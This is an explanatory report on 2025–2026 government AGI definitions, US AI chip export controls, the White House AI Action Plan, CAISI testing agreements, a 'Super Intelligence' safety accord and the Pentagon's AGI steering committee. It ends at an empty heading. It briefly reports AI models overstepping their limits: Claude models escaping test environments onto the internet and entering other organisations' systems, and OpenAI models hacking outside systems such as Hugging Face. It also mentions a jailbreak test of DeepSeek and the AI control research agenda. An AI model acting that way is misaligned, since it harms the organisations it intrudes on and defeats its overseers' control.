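# Governments' plans for artificial general intelligence and the politics of AI chip exports and compute agreements in 2025

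## AGI, AI chips and export controls: the background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of tasks. In 2025 several governments began to include AGI in laws, bills and strategies, and the United States rewrote the terms on which other countries may buy the specialised chips that AI developers depend on. The two subjects are linked because many officials believe that chip supply decides who can build the most capable AI, and the United States has legal power over much of that supply.

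### What governments mean by AGI

Official definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system has to be. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, set a very high bar. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". It urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

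Senator Mike Rounds used a much less demanding definition of AGI in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. The bill counts a system as AGI if it has "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) mentions AGI briefly in a passage on why Europe needs very large data centres, describing it as "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities".

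A system that matched an ordinary office worker at most desk tasks could meet Rounds's definition but would fall far short of the USCC's. Rounds also required only the potential to reach that level, and neither Rounds nor the European Commission specified which humans they meant. None of the three definitions includes a test that officials could run. A group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus later tried to supply one with a framework for scoring how far current AI falls short of AGI, as AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* reported.

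The meaning of "superintelligence" is no more settled. A 2025 strategy paper on AI and national security by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang uses it for AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "artificial superintelligence", but their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is close to what Rounds called AGI, so the same system could be part of a Pentagon adoption strategy under Rounds's bill and illegal under Sanders and Casar's.

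None of these texts gave AGI a general legal meaning. Strategies and advisory reports do not bind anyone, a bill has no force until Congress enacts it, and Rounds's definition would apply only within its own section of the law. A House amendment of June 2026 added another version. Legislators who want a rule they can enforce tend to use a number instead. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence, but the duties in their bill fall on developers of any system whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. This kind of trigger, which developers can measure by counting calculations, is called a training threshold.

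### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

US official language has also become confusing since September 2026, because it now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. President Donald Trump had already begun using the term this way in public, which Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the older term came into use, as quoted in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

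The order changed only the name of AI. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), explained that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition includes spam filters. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) put the deadline at 28 November.

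Usage was still inconsistent in early December. Giella found that the State Department's web page on Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, described the project as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. So the federal Super Intelligence Task Force is a task force on AI, while Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence in a much narrower sense.

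### What an AI chip does, and who makes it

An AI model is mainly a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplying huge grids of numbers. An advanced AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, and fast memory beside the processor supplies it with data. "Compute" means the processing power that such chips provide.

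Developers link the chips in large numbers. The best-equipped supercomputers in the European Commission's AI Factories programme had up to 25,000 advanced processors each, and the Commission wanted "gigafactories" with more than 100,000. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, a plausible figure, 25,000 H100s need about 117 days to reach the 10^26 operations in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and 100,000 need about 29 days.

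Few companies can supply this hardware. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that AI developers buy. AMD sells a rival line, and Google and Amazon design their own. Nearly all of these firms rely on one manufacturer, TSMC, whose most advanced plants are in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need fast memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A newcomer would have to replace several of these suppliers, each of which spent decades and many billions of dollars developing its technology.

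That concentration lets a handful of governments block chip exports. The United States has the broadest reach because it claims legal authority over many foreign-made chips whose production relies on American software or equipment. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged in 2024 that the United States and like-minded countries held the advantage in advanced semiconductors and that China was working aggressively to close the gap.

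### How US rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, rates chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number). Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into the most tightly controlled class.

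| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP (speed × 16) | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 330% |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 49% |

Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but 8-bit numbers are half as long, so the score is about the same. BIS applies a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without it, a company could sell several small chips, each under the limit, to do the work of one large one.

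Nvidia designed the H20 for China around these numbers. A lower tier of the rules begins at a TPP of 2,400 for some chips, and the H20 has a TPP of 2,368. But TPP doesn't measure memory, where the H20 is slightly better than the H100. Memory matters a great deal for running a finished model, so TPP understates how useful the H20 is for that.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer, for example to ship H100 servers to a data centre company in Riyadh.

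1. The supplier classifies the item. The H100's TPP puts it in category 3A090 of the US control list, and servers built around it go in 4A090.
2. The supplier checks the destination. Saudi Arabia is one of the countries for which BIS has required a licence for such chips since 2023.
3. Next comes the end user. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that face extra restrictions, and a buyer whose parent company has its headquarters in China needs a licence even if the data centre is somewhere else.
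4. The supplier also has to consider the end use. Work on weapons or for military intelligence can bring in further restrictions, including for goods that would otherwise travel freely.
5. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Its review policy sets the starting point: a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or a decision case by case. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as a ban on resale or regular reports on who uses the chips.

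Two gaps in this procedure recur in the disputes of 2025. One is diversion, in which a permitted buyer, or a later one, passes the chips on to a forbidden buyer. US rules prohibit this, but BIS has to detect it. The other is remote access. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in a foreign data centre imports nothing, and the 2025 rules generally allowed it to rent them without a licence. The USCC warned of such "leakage" of computing power through the cloud. To address it, governments usually propose know-your-customer checks, which require data centre operators to establish who is using their chips.

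The modern controls date from October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, along with some advanced chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but much the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with measures of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which brought both chips under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the Gulf states, partly out of concern that chips would be diverted to China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules.

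### Why chips matter to the race for AGI

The argument linking chips to AGI begins with the fact that training models with more compute has generally made them more capable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that once AI agents can do skilled work, each additional chip runs more of them, so a country's stock of chips begins to act like an addition to its workforce. Chips are also physical objects made in a few factories, which makes them far easier to count and withhold than ideas or software. The paper compares them to uranium. If all this holds, a government that controls chips can slow a rival's progress towards AGI, speed up a friend's, and keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them.

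People who accept the premise support different policies. The USCC wanted the United States to win a race against China. Hendrycks and colleagues were more worried about the effects of a race. They expected the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. They aimed their chip controls mainly at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They also wanted better security for model weights, because anyone who steals them avoids the cost of training.

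Compute matters, but it does not alone determine progress in AI, because methods improve as well. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) put gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 per cent a year and expected any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly twelve months. On those figures, withholding chips delays a rival but does not shut it out. Ball also noted that many training thresholds would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to further training after the main run.

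Efficiency gains also help the country with the most chips, so its lead in compute may last despite them. They do more to weaken the argument that chip controls prevent misuse. A capability that needs a giant data centre this year may need only a modest one in two years, and if a developer publishes a model's weights, others can remove its safeguards with very little compute. Chip controls are therefore more likely to influence who reaches AGI first than to determine who can misuse it afterwards.

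### Two kinds of tariff

In 2025 the Trump administration bargained with both export controls, which restrict what leaves the United States, and tariffs, which tax what comes in. From April 2025 Trump set a "reciprocal" tariff rate for each trading partner under an emergency powers law, then offered lower rates in exchange for concessions, some of which concerned technology. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not authorise tariffs. Section 232 tariffs apply to types of product rather than to countries. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the Commerce Department investigates whether imports of a product such as steel or semiconductors threaten national security, and the president may then tax them. Trump exempted semiconductors from the reciprocal tariffs, and the Commerce Department opened a Section 232 investigation into them in April 2025, so chip-producing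 countries had two separate rates to negotiate.

When China tightened its controls on rare earth metals in October 2025, Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the existing 30 per cent, and export controls on critical software, AI Safety Newsletter reported.

### Main events of 2025

- 13 January: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with limits on chip exports by country.
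- 2 April: Trump announces the reciprocal tariffs.
- 9 April: The European Commission publishes its AI Continent Action Plan. US officials tell Nvidia that it now needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- 13 May: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Trump begins a Gulf tour that produces chip and data centre deals.
- 23 July: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 26 July: China publishes an action plan on global AI governance.
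- 31 July: Rounds introduces the bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI.
- 18 September: The United States and the United Kingdom sign a technology agreement.
- 29 September: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their bill to test advanced AI.
- 26 October: The United States and Malaysia sign a trade agreement.
- 30 October: Trump and Xi Jinping agree a trade truce in South Korea.
- 8 December: Trump says that Nvidia may sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China.

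## The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the Trump administration's main statement of AI strategy. Its stated aim is "global dominance" in AI, on the reasoning that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. President Trump ordered the plan in January 2025 through Executive Order 14179, which gave officials 180 days to produce it. The plan is not an executive order (AI Law Wiki, *America's AI Action Plan*). It contains more than 90 policy actions by Global Government Forum's count (*US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*, 2025), and agencies have to carry them out with their existing powers and money or with what Congress gives them.

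The actions fall under three pillars. Under innovation, the White House wanted agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, support open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) and use more AI themselves. The infrastructure pillar covers faster permits for data centres and chip factories, a larger electricity grid and more electricians. The international pillar combines sales of American AI systems to allies with controls on what reaches adversaries.

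### Measures that prepare for more capable AI

Several of the recommendations would help the government cope with systems much more capable than those of 2025, although the White House did not group them that way. The plan assigns many of them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It tests models but cannot license or block them.

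The table lists the agencies responsible for each measure and the means available to them, based on the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). None of these measures has a deadline. The closest any comes to a timetable is a request that CAISI convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share what they have learned about testing.

| Measure | Who acts | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of frontier models | CAISI, with agencies that know weapons and cyber risks | Partnership with developers |
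| Interpretability and robustness | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Research programmes |
| Incident response | NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the defence, homeland security and intelligence departments | Standards, and instructions to federal agencies |
| Biosecurity screening | Agencies that fund science, with no named lead; the White House science office on data sharing | Conditions on federal funding |
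| Secure data centres | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST | Technical standards for government systems |

The plan called for testing because the most powerful AI systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI was to examine American models for these risks, look for backdoors in adversaries' models, and recruit leading researchers to keep its tests up to date. The plan set no consequences for a bad result and left developers to decide whether and how to release their models. A company could therefore still release a model after CAISI told it that the model could help a novice make a pathogen.

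The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It asked DARPA for a programme covering interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control systems and resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. It also called for a hackathon in which university researchers would search AI systems for weaknesses.

The incident response measures are meant to keep critical services running when an AI system fails. NIST would work with industry to account for AI in the standards and portable equipment that response teams use. CISA would revise its playbooks so that federal security chiefs consult their agency's AI officer, and CAISI where appropriate, during an incident. A new centre under the Department of Homeland Security would pass warnings about AI security threats to operators of power grids and other infrastructure.

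Biosecurity screening is the most forceful of these measures. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and careful suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and verify the customer. The White House wanted every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers with robust screening, a requirement that would not cover laboratories with only private funding. It asked for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. It also wanted suppliers to share data, which would make it harder for a customer refused by one supplier to buy from another.

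The data centre standards cover facilities that run military and intelligence workloads, which the White House wanted to withstand attack by the most capable foreign states. But developers train and store their frontier models in commercial data centres, where the plan offers only collaboration between government and developers against hackers and insider threats. This leaves a gap in the protection of model weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues had wanted better secured.

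The White House also asked intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and it asked the Pentagon to arrange for priority access to commercial computing power during a national emergency. A research hub at the Department of Labor would plan for a range of possible effects of AI on jobs.

The White House recommended enforcing export controls more strictly and widening their coverage. It asked the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials to trace where smugglers divert chips, to increase checks on buyers in high-risk countries, and to explore location verification on the chips themselves. It also recommended new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, because existing rules covered complete systems but omitted many of their parts. It wanted allies to adopt matching controls. If they sold China what American firms were barred from selling,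 the United States could use secondary tariffs or its authority over foreign-made goods under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. A companion programme would promote exports of complete American AI systems to friendly countries.

### The missing subject of AGI

The law professors Martin and Kelly argued in *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan* that the plan increases the danger from AGI in two ways. It encourages a nationalistic race and adds competitors to it through open-weight models, cheaper access to computing and technology exports. It also weakens the rules that might have made those competitors careful. Martin and Kelly feared that some company or state would then reach AGI on systems connected to the internet, without the isolation that biologists use for lethal pathogens. They accepted that AGI might be unlikely in the next few decades but based their case on the size of the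 possible harm. They proposed a narrow, binding treaty on the conditions under which developers may build such systems, perhaps beginning with only the leading AI states.

The plan's text supports part of this criticism. It never mentions AGI or discusses people losing control of an AI system. The frontier risks it lists come from criminals, terrorists and foreign governments. Even the passage on interpretability justifies the research by its military usefulness, since commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. But a government worried about loss of control would fund much the same research, and Martin and Kelly discuss neither that programme nor CAISI's testing.

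They also overstated the deregulation by writing that the plan requires officials to identify and repeal all federal and state rules that hinder AI. The plan tells federal agencies to "identify, revise, or repeal" their own rules, and it pressures states mainly by steering discretionary funding away from those with burdensome AI laws. It says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws but doesn't define them. The race also began before the plan, since the USCC had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI the year before.

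The administration argued that a country prepares for powerful AI by building it first and using it widely. In its view, American models are the most advanced, so their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have later, and testing them at home gives the government time to respond. Infrastructure matters because American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid. Adoption matters because large organisations are slow to use existing models, including tools that could defend hospitals and utilities with small security budgets. The administration also argued that heavy early regulation would slow all of this down, and that allies who could not buy American systems would turn to rivals.

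This is a reasonable answer to threats from abroad. It is much weaker when the leading model is itself the hazard, because a larger lead then only means that the United States faces the problem first. By September 2026 the problem had appeared in mild incidents that did not require a foreign adversary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

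### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

CAISI has expanded its access to frontier models. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the new agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release, and the developer may supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can then measure what a model can do, even where the public version might refuse.

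CAISI has also tested Chinese models, as the White House asked. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The result helps organisations choose a model by showing how easily people can misuse it, but it doesn't show whether a model would act against its operators.

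CAISI's budget may limit how much more it can do. IFP, a think tank, has proposed that Congress give the center at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly.

A second route for testing opened on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* found only two corporate statements on the order, from Microsoft and Anthropic, and both welcomed it. In August officials and the leading companies met at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the text private and that smaller AI companies complained. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority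 access to frontier systems and asked Trump to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what the companies have agreed to or whether they are complying.

Adoption moved faster. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

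### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later announcements list under its parent, SpaceX. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not a signatory. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight, which Mascellino describes:

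1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

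The first layer goes beyond the 2025 plan because it treats a model's own conduct as a risk. The other three are based on how banks and listed companies audit themselves. They can show that a company follows its own procedures, but that helps only if the procedures are good.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the industry should police itself. He told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance also supported working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories disagreed with some of Trump's circle about how far the accord goes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only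 "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the approach and argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Some of his scepticism is supported by a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord presumably also has auditors and a board committee because an internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it.

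The accord had no dates, but a federal task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed some deadlines with the six companies in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, without any audit having been done.

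The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. If the count began that day, the period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

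### What binds companies

CAISI's testing, the private framework, the accord and the December deadlines are all voluntary for developers. The accord has no enforcement mechanism and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it mentions that Congress or regulators may later turn its measures into law. Trump has so far opposed federal legislation, and Congress has not passed the bills that would impose such requirements. In January 2026 the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) noted that many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier bipartisan House report matched the plan. But by September, House Speaker Mike Johnson was saying that advances in the technology had made that report's proposals obsolete.

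The plan's compulsory measures rely on public money and export law. Biosecurity screening becomes mandatory for a laboratory when an agency makes it a condition of a grant. AI developers that want federal contracts must meet the government's terms, which under the plan include keeping their systems free from "top-down ideological bias". Chip exporters must obey the Commerce Department's rules, regardless of any promises they have made to the White House.

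Companies also remain subject to state law and the courts. OpenAI faces a class action after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs say the hack broke California's computer fraud law, and that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously.

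## The Pentagon's committee on artificial general intelligence

The AI Action Plan did not mention AGI, but Congress put the term into law five months later. Section 1535 of the annual defence act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee is made up of senior Pentagon officials and must prepare the department for systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

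### From Rounds's bill to section 1535

Senator Mike Rounds proposed the committee in S. 2604 in July 2025 as the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. It became law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe as one of the few bills that Congress treats as "must-pass" every year. The final text combines ideas from section 1626 of the Senate's version and section 235 of the House's, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The group says it helped shape both.

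Rounds gave the committee five duties and section 1535 gives it six. The table compares them, using the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

| Section 1535 | S. 2604 |
|---|---|
| Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks | No equivalent |
| Forecast, over several time horizons, the technologies that could enable AGI | Analyse the current trajectory of much the same technologies |
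| Assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI | Assess adversaries' progress towards AGI |
| Analyse how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders | Analyse the military uses and implications of AGI |
| Develop a strategy for adopting, governing and overseeing advanced AI | Develop a strategy for adopting AGI |
| Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and devise defences | The same, for AGI only |

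The technologies in the second row include frontier models, AI agents, chips modelled on the brain, new chip designs and the infrastructure to run AI at scale.

The biggest changes are in the strategy. Rounds asked for ethical and policy guardrails without specifying their purpose. Section 1535 adds technical guardrails and states that they should keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical and prevent misuse. It also calls for consideration of whether commanders could still oversee their missions and override an AI system. Rounds had wanted the committee to consider loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and public-private partnerships as ways to pay for AGI. The final text drops all of these and calls only for broad estimates of the money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

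Negotiators also dropped the definition of AGI. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier version of the defence bill had the same wording as Rounds's. The enacted law uses "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it, although it defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

The omission doesn't stop the committee from working, because most of its duties also cover "advanced" or "general purpose" AI. But it leaves the members free to choose what AGI means. They could report that neither the United States nor China is close to AGI by setting a high bar, or conclude the opposite by setting a low one. The first duty is similarly unclear because it concerns systems more advanced than any "existing" ones. If that means existing in December 2025, the policy should already cover the models of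 2026. If it means existing whenever the committee meets, the policy never applies to a model that the Pentagon is using.

### Who sits on the committee

Section 1535 keeps Rounds's list of members. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, who runs the department day to day, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior military officer, co-chair the committee. The second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau are members. So are four under secretaries (for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget) and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the Pentagon's AI office. The Secretary may add representatives of the military departments, defence innovation centres and other parts of the Pentagon.

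The committee has no seats reserved for AI developers, outside scientists or civilian agencies. Its members can consult them, but a few companies hold most of the knowledge about the next generation of models. A good forecast will therefore depend on what those companies choose to tell the committee.

### What the committee can and cannot do

The committee's duties are limited to producing documents. It cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, and it doesn't test models itself. CAISI tests models on the civilian side, and section 1533 of the same act gives that job to a separate team inside the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the team's task as developing a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security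 requirements. The framework is due in June 2027, four months after the committee's report.

The committee's members have the authority to act on its conclusions. If they agreed that no AI agent should run on a military network unless it can be shut down, the Deputy Secretary could issue that as policy and the comptroller could put the cost in the budget request. The members could also tell intelligence agencies which questions about Chinese AI matter most. A working group of junior experts might write a better forecast, but it could not take any of these steps.

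Basumallik and colleagues see value in that seniority because Pentagon programmes compete fiercely for money and leaders' attention, and a report to Congress can help AGI programmes secure both. The Pentagon has used similar committees to push software modernisation and autonomous systems. But Basumallik and colleagues warn that the committee could become "a box-checking exercise". Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget, and busy officials may send subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle a dispute between the Army and the Air Force.

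The law also requires very little of the committee. It must meet at least once every three months, a requirement absent from Rounds's bill, so it could hold only three or four meetings before its report is due. The Deputy Secretary must submit the report in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary, and must make the unclassified part public. The law sets no deadline for publication and requires nothing specific from the committee in the 11 months between the report and the end of its mandate. Basumallik and colleagues think that period could matter more than the report, since the members could use it to carry out their recommendations, but only if Congress keeps asking about progress.

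### Whether the committee exists

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but as of 30 June Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material on its creation or a first meeting. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so it may still have met the deadline. Outsiders may therefore not learn what the committee has done until its report appears.

At least one senator tried to find out earlier. On 3 March 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days. The letter, in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), also suggests a research agenda that is much more specific than the law. Banks wanted the committee to examine:

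- how well the United States can predict what a Chinese model will do before its release
- what Chinese scientists and officials believe about AGI and superintelligence
- whether AI could become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and whether that would give one country a lasting lead
- how Chinese developers' security compares with that of American companies
- how China might sabotage or poison American AI development
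- whether power use, cooling or chip shipments would reveal a secret data centre.

Most of these questions have answers that evidence could support or undermine, unlike the instruction to "assess the possible trajectories of adversaries". They concern China almost exclusively. Banks did not ask how the Pentagon would keep control of its own systems, although section 1535 covers that question.

Hegseth has meanwhile made policy without waiting for the committee. The AI strategy published in January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it creates a board to remove obstacles to adoption. Kraus warns that this attitude might make the Pentagon's model assessments less cautious than the wording of the defence act suggests. It could also make the steering committee less cautious, because its co-chairs have to write a "risk-informed"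 strategy for a secretary who already considers moving too slowly the greater risk. In June 2026 Trump also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules to bring in the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell about four months before the committee's report.

### The October 2026 audit

The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the most likely source of expertise for the committee, has had trouble with its existing work. It oversees the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make military AI lawful, reliable and trustworthy enough for soldiers to use. *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that Congress's Government Accountability Office published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies the policy. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

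That month the office had filled three of its 10 authorised positions for responsible AI, and in April the Pentagon still had to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The council meant to resolve problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

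The council is an uncomfortable precedent for the steering committee because it was also an internal forum whose members had other jobs. But GAO did not audit the committee, and a shortage of staff for today's systems isn't direct evidence about planning for AGI. GAO recommended that the office define the council's roles and how often it meets. Section 1535 legally requires the steering committee to hold a minimum number of meetings, but that won't help much if nobody has time to prepare for them.

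The AI office has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 its head reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, who now co-chairs the committee. The Pentagon then placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting principal deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office move "much more quickly". Both could be true, since an office closer to the engineers may deliver software faster but have less influence over policy. The office's head and the under secretary both sit on the committee, where the head could find it awkward to disagree with a superior.

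After Trump's order on terminology, the Pentagon renamed its frontier AI organization the Super Intelligence Office, which has nothing to do with AGI. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in late November the office's website listed only two officials, after earlier versions had named more. One anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were unfilled, which the department could easily have corrected but did not. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running Maven, the military's main AI system for command and intelligence.

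### Harrigan's AGI Preparedness Initiative

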